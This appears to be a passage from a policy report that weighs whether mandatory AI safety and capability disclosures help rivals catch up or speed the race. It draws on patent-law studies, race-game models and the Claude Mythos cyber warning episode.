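Some of the disagreement comes from how each organisation measures the lag. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, but five months if counted from the day before Gemini 3 Pro was released. Both methods are reasonable, but neither quite measures how long Moonshot needed to copy anything.

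How Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, compared with American models depended on the test. In July 2026 it finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. The British and American institutes then tested the model on writing software exploits, and it fell far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That result has a large margin of error because CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber skill from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

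The gaps in the table also do not cover the competitors best placed to use a disclosure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 between February and April 2026, and the three models scored within about half a point of one another on Epoch AI's index. The lag among these companies is weeks, so copying from a safety report could not shorten it by much.

### Other ways to catch up

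A follower could have closed these gaps without reading any safety reports. The most effective way may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens, or word fragments. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of its R1 model's skill to smaller models. One of these scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3 percent for R1.

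Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Distillation requires only access to the product, so a developer's exposure depends on whether it releases its best model, not on how much safety evidence it publishes. Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did much better on some tests than on others.

Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs, gossip or publish ordinary papers. Leading companies learn this way too, by reading papers from developers with less computing power, such as DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks computing power matters more than any of these channels. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so a change in the supply of chips could change the gap even if no knowledge spread. The measured gap also shrinks when a leading company holds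 back its strongest model, even though its followers are no closer to matching what the company can build.

Comparing the gaps before and after a disclosure law, such as California's, doesn't isolate the law's effect. AISI's gap in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's general gap rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. There is also no unaffected group for comparison, because entrants everywhere could read the new documents.

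### What happened when patents came out sooner

Patents offer a better test, because a change in American law made inventions public earlier, while European law stayed the same. Until then, the US patent office published an application only if it granted the patent. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing (Hegde and Luo 2018, *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*). The law made the most difference for applications that took a long time to be granted. An application that took 40 months would now be published 22 months earlier, compared with only two months earlier for one that took 20 months.

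Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents affected by the law with their unaffected European "twins". The law brought publication forward by about a year and a half on average. Later inventors then cited the American patents more often and sooner, which suggests that knowledge spread faster. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between distant but related ones. Inventors seem to have used the earlier information partly to avoid repeating each other's work, so not every reader became a closer competitor.

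The working-paper version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), also reports that firms exposed to patent-grant delays one standard deviation longer raised their spending on research and development by 4 percent after the law. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, the three researchers used their findings to challenge a bill that would have restricted early publication.

Disclosure may weaken the disclosing firms' incentive to invest. In a 2021 study of the same law, Kim and Valentine found that firms whose own patents revealed more to competitors invested less in innovation. This is consistent with the 4 percent rise because most firms both read and file patents. An AI incumbent that has to publish far more than it can learn from others would be closer to the firms whose patents revealed more.

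*Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* studies the same law and also finds more citations, but the additional citations did not reach further geographically, and they came from slightly closer fields of technology than before. It concludes that earlier disclosure mainly helps inventors who already have the attention and skill to use it. If the same holds in AI, an established laboratory would gain more from a competitor's report than a new company would.

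These results probably overstate how much a safety report could help an entrant, because a patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. That puts it near the top of the ranking, with training details. However, a patent gives its owner legal protection against copying, while a developer that publishes a trade secret loses the secret. The timing also differs. If AI developers could wait 18 months before publishing, the followers in the table would have caught up long before publication.

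### Known facts and small details

Bommasani and colleagues argue in their report for California that a developer loses little or nothing by publishing what competitors already know. They would send sensitive commercial information to the government instead, if the government can keep it secure. They also believe that industry norms are so immature that companies could disclose more without giving up anything else of value. The transparency researchers found some support for this when they got new information from companies just by asking.

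One objection is that small details add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entrant has 16 equally promising training recipes, only one of which works, and needs two weeks to try each. Finding the one that works takes 17 weeks on average if the entrant tries them one at a time. If the incumbent publishes a harmless-looking detail that rules out half of them, the average falls to 9 weeks. A second such detail cuts it to 5 weeks, a third to 3 and a fourth to 2. The four details together save 15 weeks, although none of them reveals the recipe on its own.

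The same example partly supports the California argument. A competitor that already knew three of the four details would save only one week by learning the last, while a newcomer that knew none would save eight weeks by learning its first. So how much a published detail helps a competitor depends on which competitor reads it, and "what competitors already know" differs between Google and a start-up. This matters less for bare scores and risk summaries, which rule out few recipes for anyone.

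Outsiders use the details a developer reveals to infer others. Epoch AI used the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models to infer that they could plausibly be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. OpenAI had to reveal that speed to sell the product. A disclosure that looked harmless could supply a missing part of such an estimate, and the developer would have trouble proving this beforehand. An official would also have trouble checking a developer's claim that its competitors don't yet know something.

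California's statute avoids most of this by requiring summaries and letting developers redact trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues want more transparency in some areas, including whether developers collect their training data from the internet, license it or pay people to produce it. The largest developers may already know most of this about one another, but a newcomer would learn which kinds of data were worth paying for.

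## How published capability levels change the race

A competitor can learn from a published result how far ahead or behind it is, even if it finds nothing to copy. This knowledge may change how much it spends on research and how carefully it tests its models. The incumbent may also change its plans because it knows that competitors have read the result. Economists and political scientists have studied this effect mainly with formal models, and the evidence from AI is little more than an anecdote.

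### A race that the best score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the simplest model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

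A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are fixed and no team can use another's work, so information can only affect how much safety each team gives up for speed.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth just under s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

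s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses to be as safe as its lead, Δ, allows without losing, so it sets s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, it has to choose its safety level without knowing the gap between the teams. With two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/µ. Giving up a small amount of safety ε causes more disasters in the races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε·x/µ. But it also raises the team's chance of winning by ε/((1 − s′)µ), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, and each extra win is worth e·s. The expected loss and gain are equal when s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1.

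In this example, e = 1, µ = 2 and the leader's capability is 1.5. The follower's capability is either 0.6 (a wide gap) or 1.3 (a narrow gap).

| Gap | What each team knows | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Scores | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (0.9) | Own capability | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.30 | 25% |
| Wide (0.9) | Both capabilities | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 10% |
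| Narrow (0.2) | Own capability | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 and 0.65 | 25% |
| Narrow (0.2) | Both capabilities | 0.20 | 0 | 1.30 and 1.30 | 80% |

Publishing capability levels makes the race safer when the capability gap is wide and much more dangerous when it is narrow. With a wide gap, the leader slows down to take more care while the follower drops its precautions. With a narrow gap, both teams hurry. If a higher score means an earlier finish, publication shrinks the lag to almost nothing in both cases (the leader wins ties), so a shorter lag can go with either lower or higher risk.

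Averaging over all possible capabilities shows which effect is larger. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

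When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes large risks whenever another team is close behind. This happens more often, so publication makes the race riskier. But if enmity is low and the range of capability is small, publication makes the race safer. With five teams, publication barely changes the risk.

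Risk is lowest in the column where no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, when they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so a disclosure law could at most move them from the private-information column to the public-information one.

### When the better team can lose

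Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still finish first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore made winning uncertain. The players are two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and they choose between safety and performance as in the earlier model. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

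1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m = 1, 77 percent if m = 6, and 98 percent if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three information settings. In the unknown setting, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same safety level. In the private setting, each state knows only its own capability, and more capable states choose more safety. In the public setting, each state knows both capabilities, and the gap between them matters most to how much safety each chooses. The unknown setting is always at least as safe as the private one, but whether the private or the public setting is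 safer depends on decisiveness.

Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners to win. Decisiveness determines how much the narrow gaps matter. Suppose two states know that they are exactly equal. If one gives up a little safety ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth e·s. The cost is ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. In equilibrium the two balance, so

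s = 2/(m·e), up to a maximum of 1.

The most dangerous case under publicity becomes much safer as m falls and luck matters more. With enmity (e) of 0.9, each state chooses a safety level of 0.11 if m = 20, 0.37 if m = 6, and full safety if m = 2. Safety recovers more slowly under private information, because the danger there comes from weak states that cut corners without knowing how strong the other is, and such states win more often when luck matters more. In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, publicity is safer when m is below about 6 and private information is safer above that.

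Weapons and space programmes illustrate the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Verified figures might have prevented that part of the race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up the space race. A rival that was only slightly ahead had publicly and undeniably demonstrated its capability, and the United States prioritised its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later.

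These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile case still shows why the accuracy of a published level matters. Khrushchev's boast was a kind of disclosure, and it caused a race because nobody could check it.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. This makes the loser's lack of caution harmless, which is hard to believe for AI because the loser releases its model too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety count as well. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it chooses to be less cautious. In the unknown setting with enmity of 0.9, safety falls by 45 percent if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, unless safety was already at its maximum. In their simulations, risk rises in the public setting too.

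Decisiveness is difficult to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain participants are of rapid progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was spending heavily and keeping its work secret.

By that standard the AI race looks decisive, since the leading developers are confident and some expect AI to take over much of their research. A developer that believes a small lead will compound has a strong reason to cut corners when a rival is close. The ordinary commercial race looks less decisive, because the leading companies' AI models were almost level in early 2026 and none of the companies had driven the others out. If the theoretical models of races are right, publicity is probably riskier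 in a race to automate research than in the race for customers.

A mandate to publish capability levels also gives competitors less new information than it might seem to, because California's transparency report is due on the day of deployment, when they can start testing the model themselves. Competitors learn the most from a published level when they cannot use the model, as with Anthropic's Mythos results.

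### Leads that discourage and leads that provoke

So far every team has stayed in the race. In many models of research competition, however, a firm that learns it is far behind gives up if it can no longer contest the lead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) explains the competitor's response by the value of investing early. News that the incumbent has passed a milestone raises that value if the market is still open, so the competitor speeds up. If the lead is insurmountable, the same news lowers the value and discourages the competitor.

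The formula for the chance of winning shows roughly how far behind an entrant can be before it gives up. Suppose that decisiveness is 10, winning is worth 10, and an entrant can spend 4 on a push that raises its performance by 0.3 (these numbers are invented). If the entrant is 0.2 behind, the push raises its chance of winning from 12 to 73 percent. That increase is worth 6.1, more than the 4 spent, so it goes ahead. If it is 1.0 behind, its chance stays below 0.1 percent even with the push, so it gives up. With a decisiveness of 1, the push would add only about 6 to 7 percentage points in either case and wouldn't be worth the money.

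The entrant's prior beliefs also matter, as they do when it decides whether to try a new training technique. An entrant that would otherwise hold back will go ahead only if it learns that the gap is narrow, and one that would otherwise go ahead will hold back only if it learns that the gap is wide.

An incumbent with an insurmountable lead has good reason to announce it. Ding describes two working papers from 2026 on this motive. Kocourek and Kováč analyze when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show a rival both that the goal is feasible and that the gap has widened, and they show that firms disclose a milestone when it discourages the rival more than it encourages it. An earlier version of the first paper, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), found that a firm reveals a breakthrough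 only if its rival has not revealed one, and only if research is costly. If research costs nothing, a follower has no reason to stop, however far behind it is.

These models suggest that a mandate would mostly reveal results that speed competitors up. Firms already announce the leads that make rivals give up, so the results they keep quiet are more likely to encourage pursuit. The argument depends on firms judging their rivals' reactions correctly. It also leaves out other reasons to announce a lead, such as attracting customers or investors, which could persuade a firm to publish even when rivals will chase it.

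Drug companies face a similar choice when a competitor reports success in a clinical trial. Yue Zhang (2024) argues in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* that such news could deter or encourage them, depending on the competitor's strength in research. A strong competitor is more likely to finish developing its drug, so its early success leaves rivals with less to gain from competing.

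In AI, the leads measured so far look contestable. Followers have stayed within months of the best models and kept releasing new ones, even though the leaders' scores have been public throughout. There is little sign that a published lead made any of them give up, though this doesn't prove that the scores encouraged them. Some of the smallest developers may have given up unnoticed, since start-ups rarely announce that they abandoned a project because of a competitor's benchmark score.

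A disclosure duty that applies equally to every firm may not be the best policy either. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff and colleagues, models firms that compete to be the first to invest in a risky project, each with its own evidence about whether the project will be profitable. In this model, welfare is highest when firms differ most in how much they disclose, and policies that promote disclosure uniformly may backfire, especially when competition is severe. The American state laws are not fully uniform, because they impose their heaviest duties only on the largest developers.

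### The Navier–Stokes rumour

OpenAI has described one case in which news of someone else's progress started a research effort within days. By its account, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, its researchers heard rumours on September 1, 2026 that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first of its agents started, the agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow can break down.

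Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported the result together with questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, gave Scientific American a somewhat different account. He said OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and alleged that the rumours led it to shift its focus to a neglected part of the question.

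In both accounts, OpenAI reacted to news of a rival's progress, though neither shows how long OpenAI would have taken without it. OpenAI also attributed the effort to a jump in its internal model's performance. The news was a rumour about a mathematical result, which no disclosure law covers. If competitors will act on rumours this quickly, a mandate may add less to pursuit than the models suggest, because in those models a competitor knows nothing until the incumbent publishes.

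### Watching a rival slow down

Published levels could also help developers slow down together. Each may be willing to hold back if the others do, but it needs to see whether they are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed g. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

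If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range covers disaster rates from 0.5 to 1 per period, where a period is the time a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability.

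Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys the model, after a delay of L periods. A firm that races secretly can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices and starts racing too. With the values above, a constant disaster rate of 0.9 once capability passes safety, and a discount rate of 3, keeping pace is worth 0.4 to each firm. Racing secretly is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and up to 0.417 if it never does. The two strategies are worth the same at L ≈ 0.61, and with any longer delay the firms cannot sustain restraint. The model's periods don't correspond to real months, but the result supports disclosing internal models before deployment.

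The American state laws do little to shorten that delay, because they do not require a public report on a model before it is deployed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside the companies could shorten it by reporting on internal progress.

Faster news doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each decide when to stop for good, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If news is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. But each firm would like to stop second, and with faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat better transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, while much better transparency restores it.

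In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers much fuller disclosure. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because none could get ahead. But they would have to publish usable findings, not just scores, which is far more than any current law requires.

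## How evidence of danger can speed up a rival

Competitors learn from a warning about a dangerous capability that a developer has made progress, even if the warning contains no scores. The warning also helps the people who have to defend against the danger, and a developer cannot warn them publicly without informing competitors too.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in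 usage credits to help them look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic's researchers left the most dangerous details out of the public account. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99 percent of the flaws still had no fix. They reported those flaws privately to the software's maintainers. For some flaws, they also published a cryptographic fingerprint, which will let anyone check later that Anthropic had the finding in April.

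Competitors still learned a lot from the announcement. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The announcement also reported the highest scores of any model on various coding tasks. Carlini and colleagues added that nobody had explicitly trained the model to hack, and that its skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A competitor could conclude that Anthropic had made a general advance with commercial uses far beyond security. Google was one of the launch partners, so at least one competitor could try the model.

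Outside tests supported the warning. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Fair or not, the charge shows that a competitor can read a safety warning as an advertisement.

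### What competitors did next

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after 16 days. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10.

This looks like pursuit, which is a rival's decision to speed up its capability research after a disclosure, but the dates don't fit. About two weeks before the warning, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining the model, the stage that uses most of the data. OpenAI also planned to close its video app, Sora, to free computing power for the new model and other priorities. A rival engaged in pursuit would also move computing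 power to a new model, but OpenAI decided to do this before Anthropic said anything in public about the danger.

Competition and general progress in cyber skills could also explain the speed. Fortune (2026) linked GPT-5.5's release, six weeks after GPT-5.4, to fierce competition for business customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that it came a week after Anthropic's latest public model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then beat that trend. Two developers improving this fast could reach the same level within weeks of each other even if neither read the other's announcements.

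OpenAI did respond in another way. A week after the warning, it opened its programme for security professionals to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most trusted ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer restrictions (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Willison (2026) called this OpenAI's answer to Mythos, but noted that the programme dated from February. Ding would not count it as pursuit, because giving defenders wider access is different from speeding up research. Ding also concludes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

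Some in China seem to have treated the warning as a target. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a cofounder of Z.ai said in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. The same month, OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* cited security researchers who thought Z.ai's newest model already matched the latest American ones at finding bugs, though it lagged in other tasks. Z.ai might have kept the same schedule without the warning. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes a more discouraged reaction, an article for Chinese founders that was pessimistic about the prospects of open laboratories with less capable models.

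The warning also brought political pressure on Anthropic. In late April the White House reportedly urged the company not to give more organisations access to Mythos. In June OpenAI updated its own cyber model to a similar level with far less fanfare or political pushback, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). A developer comparing the two cases might well decide to say less about the dangers of its next model.

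### Why a warning without scores can cause pursuit

Anthropic published scores along with its warning, so we can't tell from the episode what the warning alone would have done. In Ding's model, a warning proves only that the danger is real, so the entrant has to infer how far the incumbent has progressed.

The incumbent first tests its system and privately learns whether it has evidence of danger, which happens with probability p. Ding sets p at 0.2 in a numerical example. The incumbent also privately knows whether it has reached an advanced stage, meaning that it has a valuable lead which the entrant could still contest. Evidence of danger is more common at that stage, so the chance that the incumbent is advanced is q = 0.7 if it has such evidence and only 0.1 if it doesn't. Finally, the incumbent privately knows the cost k of verifying and preparing a warning, which is equally likely to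 be anything from 0 to C = 12.

An incumbent with evidence of danger can publish it or stay silent. The entrant sees which the incumbent does, then either keeps to its planned pace or pursues. Pursuit is worth 10 to the entrant if the incumbent is advanced (v_H) and 0 if it isn't (v_L). Pursuit also lowers the entrant's payoff by c = 3, and by a further h = 3 if the danger is confirmed, because rushing makes an accident more likely and an accident would harm the entrant too.

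Without any news, the entrant thinks there is a 22 percent chance that the incumbent is advanced. Its expected gain from pursuit is 2.2 and its expected cost is 3.6, so it keeps to its plan. After a warning the cost is 6. If m is the entrant's new estimate of the chance that the incumbent is advanced, pursuit pays when

m·v_H + (1 − m)·v_L ≥ c + h,

which means that m must be at least

u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L) = 0.6.

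A dangerous finding picked at random would raise the entrant's estimate to 0.7, which would make pursuit worthwhile. Confirming the danger makes the entrant more cautious, but in this example the news of progress has a larger effect.

The incumbent gains b from warning. This gain includes the lower risk of an accident that would hurt the incumbent itself, and any outside reward for reporting. Pursuit costs the incumbent K, a proprietary cost that Ding sets at 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for a less advanced one. If the entrant pursues with probability x after a warning, the incumbent publishes when

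k ≤ b − K·x.

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose. With b = 4, the entrant in the model pursues after about 61 percent of warnings. An advanced laboratory then publishes only if the cost of preparing the warning is below 2.18, compared with 3.39 for a less advanced one. If two laboratories had the same evidence and a cost of 3, only the less advanced one would publish.

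The entrant knows this, which limits how often it can pursue. If it pursued after every warning, only 8 percent of advanced laboratories with dangerous findings would publish, compared with 25 percent of the others. A warning would then imply only a 44 percent chance that the incumbent was advanced, and pursuit wouldn't be worthwhile. If the entrant never pursued, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, and the chance would return to 70 percent. In equilibrium, the entrant pursues just often enough to keep the chance at 60 percent, where it is indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing.

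Ding shows that when q is above u, the probability of pursuit after a warning is b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 3 + 3.6 = 6.6.

K_H is the loss of an advanced laboratory, and K_L is the loss of a less advanced one. Once the gain from warning reaches 6.6, enough advanced laboratories publish that pursuit is always worthwhile. When q is at most u, a warning never causes pursuit.

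### Rewarding developers for warnings

In Ding's model, a subsidy for reporting increases both warnings and pursuit. Suppose b rises from 4 to 5 and the entrant at first pursues as often as before. Reporting rises proportionally more among advanced laboratories than among others, so the chance that a warning comes from an advanced one rises from 60 to 63 percent. This makes pursuit worthwhile, and the entrant does it more often. The added pursuit deters some advanced laboratories from reporting until the chance falls back to 60 percent, at which point the entrant pursues after 76 percent of warnings.

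Ding's table compares two levels of reward:

| | b = 4 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | 18.18% | 33.33% |
| Other laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | 28.28% | 50.00% |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60.00% | 60.87% |
| Chance of pursuit after a warning | 60.61% | 100.00% |
| Projects that lead to a public warning | 4.24% | 7.67% |
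| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 |

The last row compares each case with a world in which nobody can warn. Defenders who act on a warning reduce the probability of an accident by σ = 0.03, and pursuit raises it by d1 = 0.04. If z is the share of dangerous findings that developers publish, the change in accident risk is

p·z·(d1·x − σ).

With b = 4, this is 0.2 × 0.212 × (0.04 × 0.606 − 0.03) ≈ −0.00024, a small reduction in risk. With b = 7, pursuit is certain and adds more risk than the defenders remove.

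In this example, warnings reduce accident risk most when the outside reward is modest. With no outside reward, b is 0.75 and warnings reduce the risk by 0.0202 percentage points. The reduction is greatest, at 0.0394 points, when b is about 2.5. It falls to zero when b is 4.95, and above that warnings make accidents more likely.

Warnings that developers publish without outside reward always reduce risk in this model. The incumbent would suffer from an accident too, so it warns only if it expects the defenders' work to reduce risk more than rivals' pursuit increases it. A reward weakens that guarantee, and publicity can be a reward. If Altman was right about marketing, Anthropic's willingness to warn is weaker evidence that the warning made the world safer. The political trouble that followed has the opposite effect because it makes warning less attractive.

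When the reward b is very small (1 or less), every laboratory might stay silent because each expects that a warning would certainly provoke pursuit. Ding considers this outcome unstable because a less advanced laboratory has more reason than an advanced one to give a warning, and the entrant should realise this.

An official would have trouble noticing the extra pursuit. As b rises towards 6.6, the published warnings remain accurate and the same share of them comes from advanced laboratories, so an official can't tell from them how competitors react. Ding suggests comparing the warnings with confidential records of every evaluation, kept by an oversight body or an outside evaluator.

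### What a mandate would change

If a mandate required advanced laboratories to publish every dangerous finding, the entrant would have no reason to discount a warning, so its estimate would be q, the full 70 percent. Ding notes that pursuit is then certain whenever q is above u. The accident risks that follow come from applying Ding's formula to a mandate and are not in the paper.

With every finding published (z = 1) and certain pursuit (x = 1), the change in accident risk is

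p·(d1 − σ) = 0.2 × (0.04 − 0.03) = 0.002,

an increase of 0.20 percentage points. Voluntary reporting with b = 4 reduced risk by 0.0244 points. The extra warnings don't cause this harm. If the entrant still pursued after only 61 percent of them, publishing every finding would reduce risk by 0.115 points. The harm comes from the entrant's greater confidence that a warning means progress.

If defenders can do enough that σ is greater than d1, the effect reverses and a mandate reduces accident risk, even though every warning causes pursuit. With σ = 0.05, for example, risk falls by 0.20 points. But voluntary warnings also do more good when σ is higher, so if the outside reward stays the same, the mandate does better than voluntary reporting only when σ is above about 0.044.

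If q is at most u, no one pursues and the argument for a mandate is much stronger. With q = 0.5 and everything else as in the first example, publishing every dangerous finding reduces risk by 0.60 points, three times as much as voluntary reporting does with b = 4.

The case for a public mandate therefore depends on how much competitors can learn about progress from a finding. They probably learned a lot from the Mythos finding, because the hacking skill came from general improvements. They would learn much less from a report that a certain trick defeats a known model's safeguards, though defenders might need that report just as badly. A law could require prompt publication of findings about weak safeguards, and slower or private disclosure of new dangerous skills.

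None of the three American state laws imposes the mandate assumed in this calculation, because they require public reports only at deployment. Ding's argument applies mainly to proposals for publishing dangerous findings before deployment, or to models that a developer does not release.

### Assumptions open to doubt

The numbers are the weakest part of the calculation. Ding chose them to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured how much risk AI defenders remove after a warning or how much pursuit adds. A small change in either can reverse the result, since the two values are 0.03 and 0.04 in the first example.

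The model also assumes that the entrant would keep to a comfortable pace if it heard nothing, but OpenAI was already moving computing power to its next AI model before April 7. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up, so a confirmed danger could only make it more careful. If all the leading companies are going that fast, the model overstates the harm from a warning. It may better describe a smaller developer, or an established one deciding whether to enter a new field.

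Ding adds the effects of defence and pursuit as if they were independent, but in cyber security they probably aren't. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw, no developer's model can exploit it in an updated system, so a rival that rushes may do less damage after a warning than before. But if the rival releases its model early, maintainers have less time for repairs. Anthropic's researchers allowed up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before publishing its details, while GPT-5.5 was out in 16 days.

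Real warnings also contain some direct evidence of capability. If a mandated warning showed exactly how advanced the incumbent was, the entrant in Ding's example would pursue it only after the 70 percent of warnings that came from advanced laboratories. The mandate would then reduce accident risk by 0.04 percentage points. So adding capability evidence could make a warning safer by stopping the entrant from pursuing laboratories that aren't ahead. But if the law also revealed the progress of laboratories that had found no danger, the entrant would pursue the advanced ones among them, and the mandate would instead increase accident risk by 0.04 percentage points.

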